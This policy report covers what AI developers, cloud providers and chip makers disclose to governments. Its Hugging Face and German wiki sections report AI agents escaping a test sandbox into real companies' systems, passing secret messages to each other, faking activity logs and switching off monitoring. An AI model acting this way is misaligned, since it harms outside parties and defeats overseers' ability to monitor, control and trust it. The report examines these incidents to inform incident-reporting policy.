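Sean Zadig, Yahoo's chief information security officer, objects on constitutional grounds. The Fourth Amendment restricts searches by the government but generally not searches that a private company makes for its own reasons. If a law made companies act on behalf of the police, Zadig argues, they might become government agents and their investigations unconstitutional searches. A court could then exclude the evidence, and a dangerous person could go free.

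This objection is much stronger against a duty to search than against a duty to report. US law requires companies to report child abuse material but not to search for it, and companies have filed millions of reports under that law. The Canadian bill generally would not require operators to search for harmful content either, according to Osler's *Bill C-34 at a glance*.

Zadig thinks a company that becomes aware of a threat has an ethical obligation to act, even if the user may not have meant it. He and Marple disagree mostly about whether the law should require a report.

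Another worry is that reporting users will stop people from asking for help. Someone frightened by their own violent thoughts may be just the person who ought to tell somebody, and the Florida sheriff's warning that users are "never truly anonymous" gives that person a reason not to. Human crisis lines already face this criticism. Trans Lifeline's *The Problem With 988* (2024) accuses the US line of violating callers' consent and compromising their safety. OpenAI has also pointed out that a police interrogation can be distressing for someone who turns out to be harmless.

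Heavy fines could make this worse. An Epoch Times article about the Canadian bill argues that unclear duties and large penalties would push companies to do more than the law requires, to the detriment of their users. That seems likely if a company can be fined for missing a threat but not for making a false report. A law could reduce the problem by also penalising reckless reports, or by protecting companies that decide in good faith not to report.

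### Regulating the policy instead of the threshold

New York University's Center on Tech Policy has proposed a compromise, summarised in the Social Science Research Council's *Between 988 and 911*. Chatbot providers would have to maintain, publish and follow a "violence escalation policy". They would refer credible, specific and imminent threats of serious violence to the authorities after a person had reviewed them. They would have discretion over content that was worrying but not clearly illegal, and could direct some users to the 988 crisis line. They would have no general duty to monitor, and their accountability would depend on whether they carried out their policy in good faith.

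This proposal avoids most of the constitutional problem and would give outsiders a standard to hold a company to. But its test for referrals is close to the one that OpenAI says the Tumbler Ridge account failed to meet in June 2025. OpenAI could have published its old threshold, followed it and still not called the RCMP. The proposal might have changed the debate beforehand, though, since Canadian officials could have read the threshold and objected to it before anyone died.

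Another option is to let someone outside the company decide what to report. After the attack, Canada's AI minister and Altman reportedly discussed having Canadian experts review flagged conversations and decide whether the police should be told, according to CIPPIC, a Canadian internet policy clinic. This would address Marple's concern about self-interest without sending every suspicion to the police. But more people would see private conversations, including many from users who had done nothing wrong.

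For now, there is a stronger case for making companies publish their thresholds and results than for writing one threshold into law. Legislators who chose a number today would be guessing at error rates that only the companies can measure. A law could require companies to count their referrals, track the outcomes, and report each case where they reviewed a user without making a referral and that user later attacked someone. After a year or two, legislators would have a much better idea of whether a lower threshold would catch more attackers or just produce more paperwork.

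Letting each company choose its own threshold also has a drawback, because users can switch companies. OpenAI told the court that the Tumbler Ridge attacker disliked ChatGPT's newer updates and wrote that she would use another AI model, and that her use of ChatGPT then fell by more than 90%. A common legal threshold would stop users from escaping scrutiny by switching to a less vigilant developer, but not by running an open-weight model on a private computer.

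## What do developers tell governments about dangerous capabilities and incidents?

Besides referring users to the police, developers have to decide when to report themselves, either because a model has become capable of something very dangerous or because it is already out of their control. They publish a good deal about both situations but promise governments little, and the laws on incident reporting did not cover the best-known incidents of 2026.

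### Promises about dangerous capabilities

A safety framework is the obvious place for a developer to promise that it will tell a government about a dangerous model. Anthropic published the first one, and 11 other companies have adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* by the research organisation GovAI.

In the May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic committed to notify "a relevant U.S. Government entity" if a model needed more than the company's basic safeguards. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and the current version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), contains no such commitment.

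GovAI leaves open whether the rewrite will do more good than harm, but thinks a company should admit its constraints rather than leave in place promises it won't keep. That is a reasonable argument for dropping a promise to pause development, since a company that pauses could lose its lead, but a poor one for dropping a promise to notify the government, which is almost no burden and does not depend on what competitors do.

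Anthropic now informs governments mainly by publishing reports. It promises a public Risk Report every three to six months on whether its models have crossed its thresholds. It also promises to publish an analysis within 30 days if a model it uses only internally poses much greater risks of sabotage or of automating AI research. It sets no such deadline for an internal model that becomes much better at designing biological weapons. It promises instead to identify the most worrying biological threats, recommend ways to detect them and "share this content with policymakers". Policymakers could receive this content without learning that a particular model had crossed the threshold.

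OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines High and Critical levels of capability and the safeguards each requires. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how the company meets its legal obligations. In it, OpenAI promises to report incidents "to appropriate authorities within the required deadlines" once it has determined that they are reportable. This promise to obey the law covers only incidents, and OpenAI does not promise to tell a government that a model has reached a new risk tier.

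In its 2025 framework, Google DeepMind wrote that it would "aim to share" information with the authorities if a model reached a threshold and posed an unmitigated, material risk to public safety. It is hard to show that a company has broken a commitment like this, whereas outsiders could in principle check whether it had sent a notice it promised to send. Google's wording also allows it not to report a dangerous model if it believes its safeguards have dealt with the risk. xAI's 2025 framework focused more on emergencies, and listed contacting the police among the steps the company might take if it learned of an imminent catastrophe.

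A company can do more than it promises, as OpenAI did on 7 August 2026 when it announced that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, an unreleased model. It had reached this conclusion only the night before, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It paused some internal work on Astra and said it would test the model with "relevant government agencies". OpenAI did not say whether any government knew before the public did.

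Governments also learn from public announcements, so it may not matter much if a company hasn't promised to notify them privately about a model it is about to sell. It matters more for a model the company keeps to itself, since there is no launch to prompt an announcement. A private notice can also include test results that would help attackers if published.

Two laws partly fill this gap. California requires large developers to send the state confidential summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The EU AI Act requires developers to notify the European Commission within two weeks when a general-purpose model's training compute passes a set threshold, though compute is only a rough proxy for how dangerous a model is.

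### What the law requires after an incident

The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law, but three states have passed laws similar to each other. California's SB 53 is already in force, while New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. All three define a reportable incident the same way, as Arnold and Llerena explain in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026). In the EU, the AI Act makes incident reporting mandatory, and a voluntary code of practice sets exact deadlines.

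The California column below is based mainly on California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), and the EU column partly on The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*:

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force? | Yes, since January 2026 | No, from 1 January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
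| Who must report | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Large developers, with revenue above $500 million | Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" |
| What they must report | "Critical safety incidents" | The same | "Serious incidents", such as deaths or serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; under the code, 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
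| Who receives the report | Governor's Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The Commission's AI Office |
| What the public sees | An anonymised annual summary, from 2027 | Annual reports by the office | No required publication |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation, for large developers | $1 million for a first violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

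In California, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. The EU code allows five days to report a cybersecurity breach and 15 days to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

The definition matters more than the deadlines. Under SB 53, a critical safety incident is one of four things:

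- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. A catastrophic risk is one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

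Only deception is reportable before anyone has suffered harm. A model that escaped its developer's control and caused $900 million in damage without hurting anyone would not be reportable under the other three categories.

Even a mandatory report can be very short. California's form must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened and whether it involved internal use. The state may pass reports to the governor, the legislature or the federal government, but the reports are exempt from public records requests, according to the text reproduced by Counsel Stack. No count of reports is public yet, because the state's first anonymised summary is not due until 2027.

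SB 53 also requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, and bars them from making materially false or misleading statements about how they do so. In February 2026, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by failing to follow its own framework when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI disputed this, and the state attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation, according to Fortune (2026).

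This makes a vague framework legally safer for a developer than a precise one. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation complained in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law offers no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement has to rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

### Who learned what about the Hugging Face breach

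In July 2026, OpenAI models taking an internal hacking test got out of their isolated environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, the site for sharing models. Several accounts make it possible to reconstruct who found out what. One of them, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), is based on a talk OpenAI gave in August.

| Date | Who learned | What they learned | From whom |
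|---|---|---|---|
| May | OpenAI | Its agents were behaving irregularly | Its own systems or staff |
| Around 4 July | A software supplier | Its product had a flaw, which OpenAI's agents had found | OpenAI |
| Around 13 July | Hugging Face | An AI agent had broken into its systems | Its own monitoring |
| By 16 July | Law enforcement | Hugging Face had suffered a breach | Hugging Face |
| 16 July | The public | The same | Hugging Face |
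| 20 July | OpenAI | Its own models were responsible | An exchange with Hugging Face |
| 21 July | The public | OpenAI's models were responsible | OpenAI |
| 28 July | The public | The models had also used accounts on four other services | OpenAI |
| Late August | The public | How the agents had behaved, and what OpenAI had missed | OpenAI and outside evaluators |

In *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face wrote that it had reported a breach of its systems to law enforcement and did not know which model was behind it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about the breach that same day, still unaware of its own role. Four days later, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials it had found in its own investigation. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them because of the attack, and OpenAI realised that the two companies were investigating the same incident.

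According to a Tom's Hardware headline, OpenAI took ten days to notify Hugging Face. On Willison's timeline, OpenAI was unaware of the incident for most of that period and told the public within about a day of finding out. A legal deadline would have done little to shorten the delay, because OpenAI was slow to detect the incident. That failure was fairly serious, given that OpenAI had noticed irregular behaviour two months earlier.

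OpenAI (2026) wrote in its July statement and updates that it had informed the software supplier and would keep notifying the owners of affected services. It did not mention telling the police or a government, though it may have done so privately.

The companies released the details in stages. By the end of July, Hugging Face had published a 23-page report, while OpenAI had added seven bullet points to its original post, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI published its own technical report in August. Its findings included evidence that training may have rewarded the agents for exploiting their surroundings, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

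OpenAI also let two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigate, but they could examine only the period from 26 June to 13 July. The San Francisco news site Mission Local reported that OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. The groups also agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of its security failures or how well it had investigated and fixed them. Their report is therefore much better evidence of what the agents did than of what OpenAI's managers knew.

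Officials had to ask OpenAI for more information about the breach. In early August, 15 state attorneys general told the company to preserve all its materials on it, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). Alabama's attorney general sent a subpoena later that month.

### Why California did not require a report

On 10 August, an official from California's Office of Emergency Services told state legislators that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Nobody had been killed or injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion, so only the deception category could have applied.

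Arnold and Llerena had worked through that category in July. They thought the models might have deceived OpenAI, but that this was hard to prove because the models might simply have used every means available to complete the task. They thought the breach probably fell outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", since OpenAI was testing hacking skills in a sealed environment and had not planned an attack on a real company. The hardest requirement to meet was that the incident show a materially increased catastrophic risk, because the breach had caused limited financial harm and no injuries.

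About two weeks after the state's testimony, METR reported that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs, which makes deception much easier to establish. Whether the breach posed a catastrophic risk is still debatable. SB 53's definition of such a risk includes cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control. The breach involved both, but on a far smaller scale than the law was written to address.

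The state therefore had to decide whether the incident was reportable before it had the information it needed. A developer has that information earlier, but it has an interest in concluding that it does not have to report.

A shorter reporting deadline helps only if it is clear when the period begins. If the breach had been reportable everywhere and each deadline had run from 20 July, when OpenAI realised what had happened, New York's 72 hours would have ended on 23 July, the EU code's five days on 25 July and California's 15 days on 4 August. OpenAI's public statement on 21 July would have come before all three. But if a regulator had decided that OpenAI discovered the incident in May, all three deadlines would have passed before the models reached Hugging Face.

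State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, argues that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the breach. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024. OpenAI opposed that bill but has since called for a stronger SB 53.

### Other incidents, and a report to Brussels

Similar incidents at other developers soon became public. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems during security tests (Anthropic, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). UK government testers reported a separate incident. CNN reported in August that Meta had confirmed a case of its own, and The Indian Express reported in September that Gemini models had entered the systems of three companies.

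The Anthropic and Meta incidents did not trigger SB 53 either, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The public learned of them mostly because the developers chose to disclose them. This was to the developers' credit, but it also means that the number of known incidents depends on how hard each company looked and how candid it was. A company with no known incidents may have better security, monitor less well or disclose less.

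The EU has received at least one formal report. Starting in the spring, OpenAI agents used a dormant German wiki to pass messages to one another for two months, making roughly 18,000 posts. According to The Next Web, outside researchers uncovered the activity. OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September, although Reuters had established that the company's leaders knew weeks earlier.

A Commission spokesperson later confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report about the wiki, but would not say when. Without the date, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI met the AI Act's requirement to report "without undue delay". If OpenAI filed in the summer, it told the regulator before the public, but if it filed after 5 September, the regulator may have heard about the wiki from the press.

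It is also unclear which rule OpenAI was following. The agents stole nothing from the wiki, and nobody has shown measurable harm, so none of the code's deadlines obviously applies. OpenAI may have filed the report out of caution, which would suggest that a vague duty backed by large fines can lead companies to report incidents that a precise definition would exclude.

Another gap in the EU's rules is that the duty to report serious incidents begins only once a model is on the European market. The duty may not have applied to the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach, which OpenAI has said was a research prototype that it never meant to release. Another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also took part, so this exemption might not cover the whole breach. The gap still matters because developers' most capable models are often unreleased, and developers sometimes test them with fewer safeguards.

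### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging unfair business practices and public nuisance. Neither claim depends on whether the breach was a critical safety incident under SB 53. Much of the suit concerns security, but two of its accusations are about disclosure.

Bonta alleges, among other things, that OpenAI's promises about safety misled the public because the company was developing models that it knew would cheat, ignore instructions and try to fool their monitors. Some of his evidence comes from OpenAI's own publications, including its report in early October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

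California also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the state's investigation. According to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of them all. It allegedly answered subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*).

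OpenAI replies that it has published a detailed technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified the organisations affected and created a framework for disclosing further cases. It also complains that the state is singling it out for a problem that every major developer has found. No court has ruled on any of this. OpenAI's reply does not really answer the accusation about the 80 incidents, because it could have been open about the Hugging Face breach and still have withheld most of the others.

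The reported parts of the complaint do not explain what counts as losing control, and many of the cases counted may have been trivial. In July, OpenAI wrote that it had found nothing else as severe as the Hugging Face breach. But the state obtained the figure through an investigation, and might never have received it through SB 53's reporting system.

The lawsuit could discourage candour, because a company that sees its technical reports quoted in a complaint may well publish shorter ones. But if safety promises had no legal consequences, a company could make them and ignore them. Penalising false reassurance, while giving some protection to honest reports of failure, would reduce the conflict between encouraging candour and enforcing safety promises.

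### Should developers have to report more?

Arnold and Llerena think the laws should cover incidents that are likely to change what a government believes about the risks, even if nobody was hurt. These would include unexpected behaviour, serious security failures and signs of advanced ability in hacking or biology. They want developers to send a simple notice first and a fuller account once the emergency is over, and they want regulators to be able to update the rules and demand more information.

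The Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that the law was never meant to cover every security breach at an AI developer. A regulator that received too many reports could struggle with them, as some police forces do with unsorted child abuse reports. But OpenAI's 80 incidents are far fewer than its child abuse reports, of which it files more than 80 every three hours. If it had sent California a paragraph about each incident, one official could have read them all in a day.

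A better objection is that developers who must report whatever they find may monitor their agents less, or test them less thoroughly, so that they have less to report. Arnold and Llerena propose minimum requirements for testing as well as reporting. They also suggest letting companies combine and anonymise some reports, so that finding a problem does not bring immediate punishment. The EU's code goes some way towards this by requiring developers to track and document relevant information, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

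None of these rules would have caught the German wiki in time if OpenAI's monitoring had missed it. However, SB 53 also lets members of the public report critical safety incidents to the state, which is useful in such cases. Researchers who found a similar site could file a report if they could tell whose agents were writing the posts and the incident met the same narrow definition.

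## What do cloud providers disclose about abuse of their computing power?

Cloud providers describe in some detail how they check the use of AI models they host for other companies, but publish very little about what those checks find. They disclose even less about customers who rent bare machines, and they typically cannot inspect those customers' code and data. US officials have instead focused on identifying these customers.

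### Rules, complaints and counts

AWS, Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud, Oracle and CoreWeave, which specialises in renting out AI chips, have similar basic rules, and all forbid illegal activity. These bans cover AI-written scams, though they don't mention AI. Oracle's standard contract has also long banned cryptocurrency mining.

Customers who use hosted models have more rules to follow. AWS tells its public-sector customers that on Bedrock, its service for hosted models, each model developer's use policy applies alongside AWS's own. Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) forbids, among other things, helping people harm themselves or make intimate images of others without their consent.

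Outsiders can report abuse to any of these companies. AWS and Google have online forms, and Microsoft has an abuse portal and an email address for problems with its AI services. Oracle and CoreWeave, like other companies that hold blocks of internet addresses in North America, must list an abuse contact in a public registry. These channels work best when the victim can tell which machine is responsible. For example, someone under attack from a rented server can look up its address and complain to the provider. But the recipient of a persuasive email written by a model on Azure can't tell from the email that Azure was involved.

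AWS, Microsoft and Google regularly publish counts of government requests for business customers' data, but these counts don't measure how often customers misbehave. The EU's Digital Services Act requires all but small hosting services to publish a yearly count of the complaints they receive about illegal content and what they did about them. These reports come closer to measuring misbehavior, but companies sort the complaints by type of content, so readers cannot tell whether the customer used an AI chip or an ordinary web server.

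CoreWeave may know particularly little about the people who ultimately use its machines. It told investors in 2025 that 62% of its 2024 revenue came from Microsoft. CoreWeave surely knows Microsoft well, but the people who use services Microsoft runs on those machines are Microsoft's customers.

Providers' clearest disclosures about notifying authorities concern child sexual abuse material, which US law requires them to report. In a copy of AWS's service terms saved by ConductAtlas, customers "agree and instruct" that AWS may review suspected material and report it. Amazon wrote in its 2024 transparency report that Bedrock rejects known abuse images and reports the matches.

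For other abuse of hosted models, Microsoft and Google say they contact the customer and then suspend access, but they do not mention the police. The companies may still call the police in an emergency, and EU law sometimes requires them to.

### Microsoft and an Israeli military unit

Microsoft showed in 2025 that a provider can learn a good deal about a customer without reading the customer's data. On 6 August, the Guardian reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was using Azure to store recordings of vast numbers of Palestinians' phone calls. Microsoft said its standard terms prohibited this kind of use and hired a law firm to investigate. On 25 September, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had cut off some cloud storage and AI services to a unit of Israel's Ministry of Defense.

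Smith wrote that the investigators had used Microsoft's own business records, such as financial statements, internal documents and staff messages, and had not looked at the customer's content. The records supported parts of the Guardian's account, including the ministry's use of AI services and of Azure storage in the Netherlands.

Microsoft cut off the services only after journalists had uncovered the surveillance. Smith acknowledged that the Guardian had information that Microsoft could not get because of its privacy commitments. In May, Microsoft had announced that an earlier review found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. That review addressed a somewhat different question, so its conclusion was not necessarily wrong.

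In its announcement, Microsoft explained its decision and described the kinds of evidence it had used, but it did not name the unit or disclose how much data the unit had stored. There was no obvious authority to notify, since the customer was part of a government.

The Guardian later reported that the unit had moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the first article and planned to transfer them to AWS. If so, Microsoft enforced its rules but may not have stopped the surveillance. Announcing a cancellation publicly does at least warn the next provider.

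### Who reads the prompts?

Providers can monitor hosted models much more closely than rented machines. Microsoft gives the most detailed account of this monitoring, for the models it sells directly on Azure, including OpenAI's. Classifiers rate prompts and outputs by type and severity of harm. Another system looks for patterns, such as repeated attempts to get around the safeguards, and scores them. Microsoft may then have an AI model check a sample of the suspicious exchanges.

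Microsoft's staff read exchanges only in some cases, such as when the automated review's confidence is too low, and they need a manager's approval to read them. If Microsoft confirms enough abuse, it emails the customer, who usually gets a chance to explain or fix the problem before losing access.

Other hosted models come with different arrangements. The Google Cloud rows below are based on Google Cloud's *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"*, and the others on AWS's and Microsoft's documentation:

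| Hosted model | What the provider stores to check for abuse | Whose staff may read it | Who can opt out | Does the developer get prompts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's, on Azure | Some suspicious traffic | Microsoft's | Approved customers, mostly those with a Microsoft account team | No |
| OpenAI's, on Bedrock (except open-weight models) | Flagged traffic, for up to 30 days | None mentioned | Eligible customers, on request | No |
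| Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, on Bedrock | All traffic, for up to 30 days | AWS's, if flagged | Eligible customers, until the end of 2026 | No |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on Google Cloud | All traffic, for up to 30 days | Google's, if flagged | Possibly some projects, with the developer's approval | Yes, Anthropic requires it |
| Most Gemini models, on Google Cloud | Flagged prompts, for up to 90 days | Google's | Customers with a Master Agreement, automatically | Google is the developer |

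Anthropic can therefore examine what customers type to Claude Fable 5 on Google Cloud but not on Bedrock. According to Microsoft, Anthropic itself runs Claude on Azure. InfoQ (2026) reported in July that flagged content can go to Anthropic's Trust and Safety team even if the customer chooses the "Hosted on Azure" option.

Providers changed these arrangements considerably during 2026. In April, AWS described its checks on Bedrock as fully automated, with no storage of prompts and no human review. By November, it was storing all traffic to two Claude models. In August, Google Cloud applied its strictest monitoring only to certain Claude models and mentioned only its own investigative tools. By November, it had extended that monitoring to several of OpenAI's GPT models and also mentioned tools run by the developers in its documentation.

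When describing this monitoring, none of the three providers says how many customers it flagged or suspended. Without these figures, outsiders cannot tell whether storing everything for 30 days catches much more abuse than storing only what a classifier flags.

The customers who can avoid human review tend to be ones the provider already knows well. Microsoft, for example, considers requests to modify abuse monitoring only from customers that its account teams manage or that belong to an eligible programme. Exempting known customers is partly reasonable, because a hospital has good reason not to want outsiders reading its prompts, and Microsoft knows how to contact the hospital if something goes wrong.

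However, a provider that knows its customer may still not know who is using the service, because the customer may have thousands of users of its own or an attacker may have taken over the account. AWS's *Resource Hijacking* describes how an attacker who controls a customer's AWS identity can send prompts to Bedrock's models and sell other people access while the customer pays. If that customer had opted out of storage, AWS would have fewer records of what the attacker did. Microsoft acknowledges that its detection may be less accurate without human review, and it may ask a customer whose activity looks suspicious to switch human review back on.

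Google also exempts customers with a Master Agreement from human review when they use Gemini 4 Argon (Cyber Permissive), a model whose name suggests that it refuses fewer hacking requests. Google may log their prompts and analyse them automatically, but it keeps the logs inside the customer's environment. It may well vet these customers carefully before giving them access, which would matter more than the monitoring, but its monitoring documentation doesn't describe any vetting.

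### When each company expects the other to watch

A developer's rules can apply to customers who use its model through another company's cloud, even if the developer does not receive their prompts. Under Microsoft's terms, for example, customers who use xAI's Grok models on Azure must follow xAI's acceptable use policy, and xAI has the right to enforce it. But Microsoft does not share prompts with the developers of models it sells this way, so xAI would generally have to learn of a violation from someone else.

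A cloud provider may not have promised to look for violations, even though the developer might reasonably expect it to. AWS writes only that Bedrock "might implement" automated checks for breaches of AWS's own rules or a developer's policy. For Claude on Azure, Microsoft instead refers customers to documentation from Anthropic, the model's developer, for how Claude's traffic is screened for harmful content.

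No public case clearly shows abuse continuing because a developer and a cloud provider each relied on the other. Outsiders would struggle to spot such a case, though, because the companies themselves might not know that anything had gone wrong.

Abusers can also hide a pattern by dividing their work between services. Suppose three companies offer the same model, and each investigates any customer with more than 50 flagged prompts in a week. A fraud ring could avoid investigation by sending 40 such prompts a week through each service instead of 120 through one. Even if one company bans the ring, the other two may never hear about it.

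Anthropic would be more likely to notice this if every provider shared prompts with it, as Google does for Claude Fable 5. But Anthropic would then receive the customers' data, which some customers will not accept. InfoQ quotes someone working with a large Dutch bank that bars its staff from using Claude through Azure because of where the data may go.

AWS's April documentation described a less intrusive approach, in which AWS could share anonymised classifier statistics with developers. Anthropic might learn from these statistics that abuse was rising on Bedrock, but it could not use them to identify the customers responsible or connect those customers with accounts it had already banned.

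### Checking who rents the machines

Know-your-customer checks are the main alternative when a provider cannot see what its customers are doing. The provider verifies the customer's name and payment details in the simplest checks. In more thorough ones, it also finds out who owns a corporate customer and looks for signs that the customer is renting the machines for someone else.

In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed making such checks compulsory. The rule would have required American providers and their foreign resellers to identify their foreign customers, and allowed the government to restrict malicious users' access, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Proposed Requirements to Mitigate Risks Posed by Malicious Use*. Providers would also have had to report within 15 days any foreign customer that trained a large AI model capable of helping with cyberattacks. A provider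 with a good enough programme for deterring abuse could have applied for an exemption from the identity checks.

Commerce does not appear to have finalised this rule. The proposed requirement to report training runs was based on Executive Order 14110, which has since been revoked. The authority for the identity checks came from an earlier order, issued in January 2021, so the revocation did not remove their legal basis.

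Since then, US officials and legislators have focused more on China's access to advanced chips than on crime. These are the main measures:

| Measure | What it does or would do | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | Made some foreign customers' training runs a warning sign that providers should look into | Commerce said in May 2025 that it would not enforce certain new requirements |
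| Remote Access Security Act | Would let Commerce restrict remote use of controlled chips | Passed the House in January 2026, awaiting a Senate vote in late July |
| Cloud Security Act | Would let providers report suspected misuse by customers linked to US adversaries | Introduced in June 2026 |
| Interim final rule on remote access | Requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that serve certain foreign companies | In force since 19 November 2026 |

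The Diffusion Rule had little effect on its own, but the government has imposed similar checks through individual export licences, according to Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026). For example, a January rule in the Federal Register (2026) made some chip exports to China conditional on the recipient using "rigorous" know-your-customer procedures to prevent unauthorised remote access.

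The two bills and the interim rule address a gap in US export law. According to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026), the law generally controlled the movement of chips but not their remote use. A Chinese company that could not import an advanced chip could therefore rent the same chip in a Southeast Asian data centre, usually without breaking US law.

The Remote Access Security Act would give Commerce explicit authority over this kind of rental. An earlier version, introduced in 2024, stalled in the Senate. In *Remote Access Security Act Letter to Senate* (2026), supporters including Americans for Responsible Innovation urged senators in February to prioritize the current version. The research institute IAPS also wants the bill to pass, but argues in *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* that the Senate's text defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly. If the bill passes,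 Commerce will still have to decide which chips and customers to cover.

In November, Commerce issued an interim rule without waiting for Congress. The rule applies to the chips in a data centre rather than to remote access itself. It requires a licence if the data centre provides "significant" computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Data centres must investigate their customers' direct and indirect owners, according to Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026).

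If a company registered in Singapore wants to rent 5,000 advanced chips in Malaysia and its parent is in Shenzhen, the data centre probably has a licensing problem, even if the company's passport scans and credit card are genuine. The rule is meant to control who gets access to chips and was never meant to catch most criminals. Fraudsters who rent a few chips to clone voices raise no problem under it unless they have a parent company that triggers the rule and use a great deal of computing power.

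### Should providers have to know and tell more?

Providers and their lawyers object to such rules partly because of the cost. The Remote Access Security Act could significantly disrupt compliance systems that companies built on a nearly 20-year-old understanding that renting out computing power is not an export, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). In response to the 2024 proposal, industry groups also warned that strict American checks could drive foreign customers to providers in other countries.

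The cost depends heavily on how many customers a provider has to check. Suppose a provider has a million customers, 200 of whom rent more than 1,000 chips. Checking everyone's identity at $10 each would cost $10 million. Investigating the ownership of the 200 largest at $5,000 each would cost $1 million. The ownership checks would be much better suited to finding a hidden Chinese parent company, but they would miss almost every ordinary fraudster.

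Privacy is a stronger objection to checking every customer. Customers can disguise much of the identifying information that providers already collect, so collecting it more carefully would achieve little. Asking for passports would be more effective, but providers would then have to protect millions of sensitive documents, most of them from people who had done nothing wrong.

Customers also expect confidentiality, but that is a much better reason to avoid reading their data than to avoid learning who they are. A bank can tell a provider who owns it without letting the provider read its loan files. Microsoft's investigation of the Israeli unit also suggests that a provider can sometimes use business records alone to decide whether to cut off a customer, at least when someone else has supplied a lead.

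Deciding what a provider should tell the government is harder. The sponsors of the Cloud Security Act argue that current law prevents providers from disclosing customers' content or records, according to IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). They presumably mean the Stored Communications Act, whose emergency exception would rarely cover a Chinese company quietly training a model.

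The bill's sponsors describe it somewhat differently. Josh Gottheimer emphasised the "legal clarity" it would give companies that want to report bad actors. John Moolenaar said it would require providers to verify their users' identities, but the lawmakers' joint description, as IANS reported it, mentions only voluntary reports. Voluntary reporting would give cloud providers much the same discretion that AI developers have over proactive referrals. Requiring each provider to publish a yearly count of its reports would add very little work and would not identify anyone.

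## What do chip makers disclose about misuse and diversion of their chips?

Chip makers rarely see how their chips are used after sale, so they have no flagged conversations or banned users to report. Their disclosures cover who bought the chips, where the chips were supposed to go and whether anyone can check that they are still there. Most concern diversion to China, because US export rules give chip makers legal obligations over diversion that they don't have over misuse such as voice-cloning fraud.

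### What Nvidia and AMD publish

In written testimony for a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive wrote that a global team evaluates potential sales, investigates customers and looks for warning signs (Huang, 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*). Nvidia has also created the posts of chief compliance officer and vice president of global intelligence, and its board has a new committee on national security and export controls.

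The statement contains no figures, such as how many customers Nvidia turned away, how many resellers it dropped or how often it told the Commerce Department about a suspicious buyer. Without such numbers, outsiders cannot tell whether Nvidia's team catches smugglers or mostly does paperwork.

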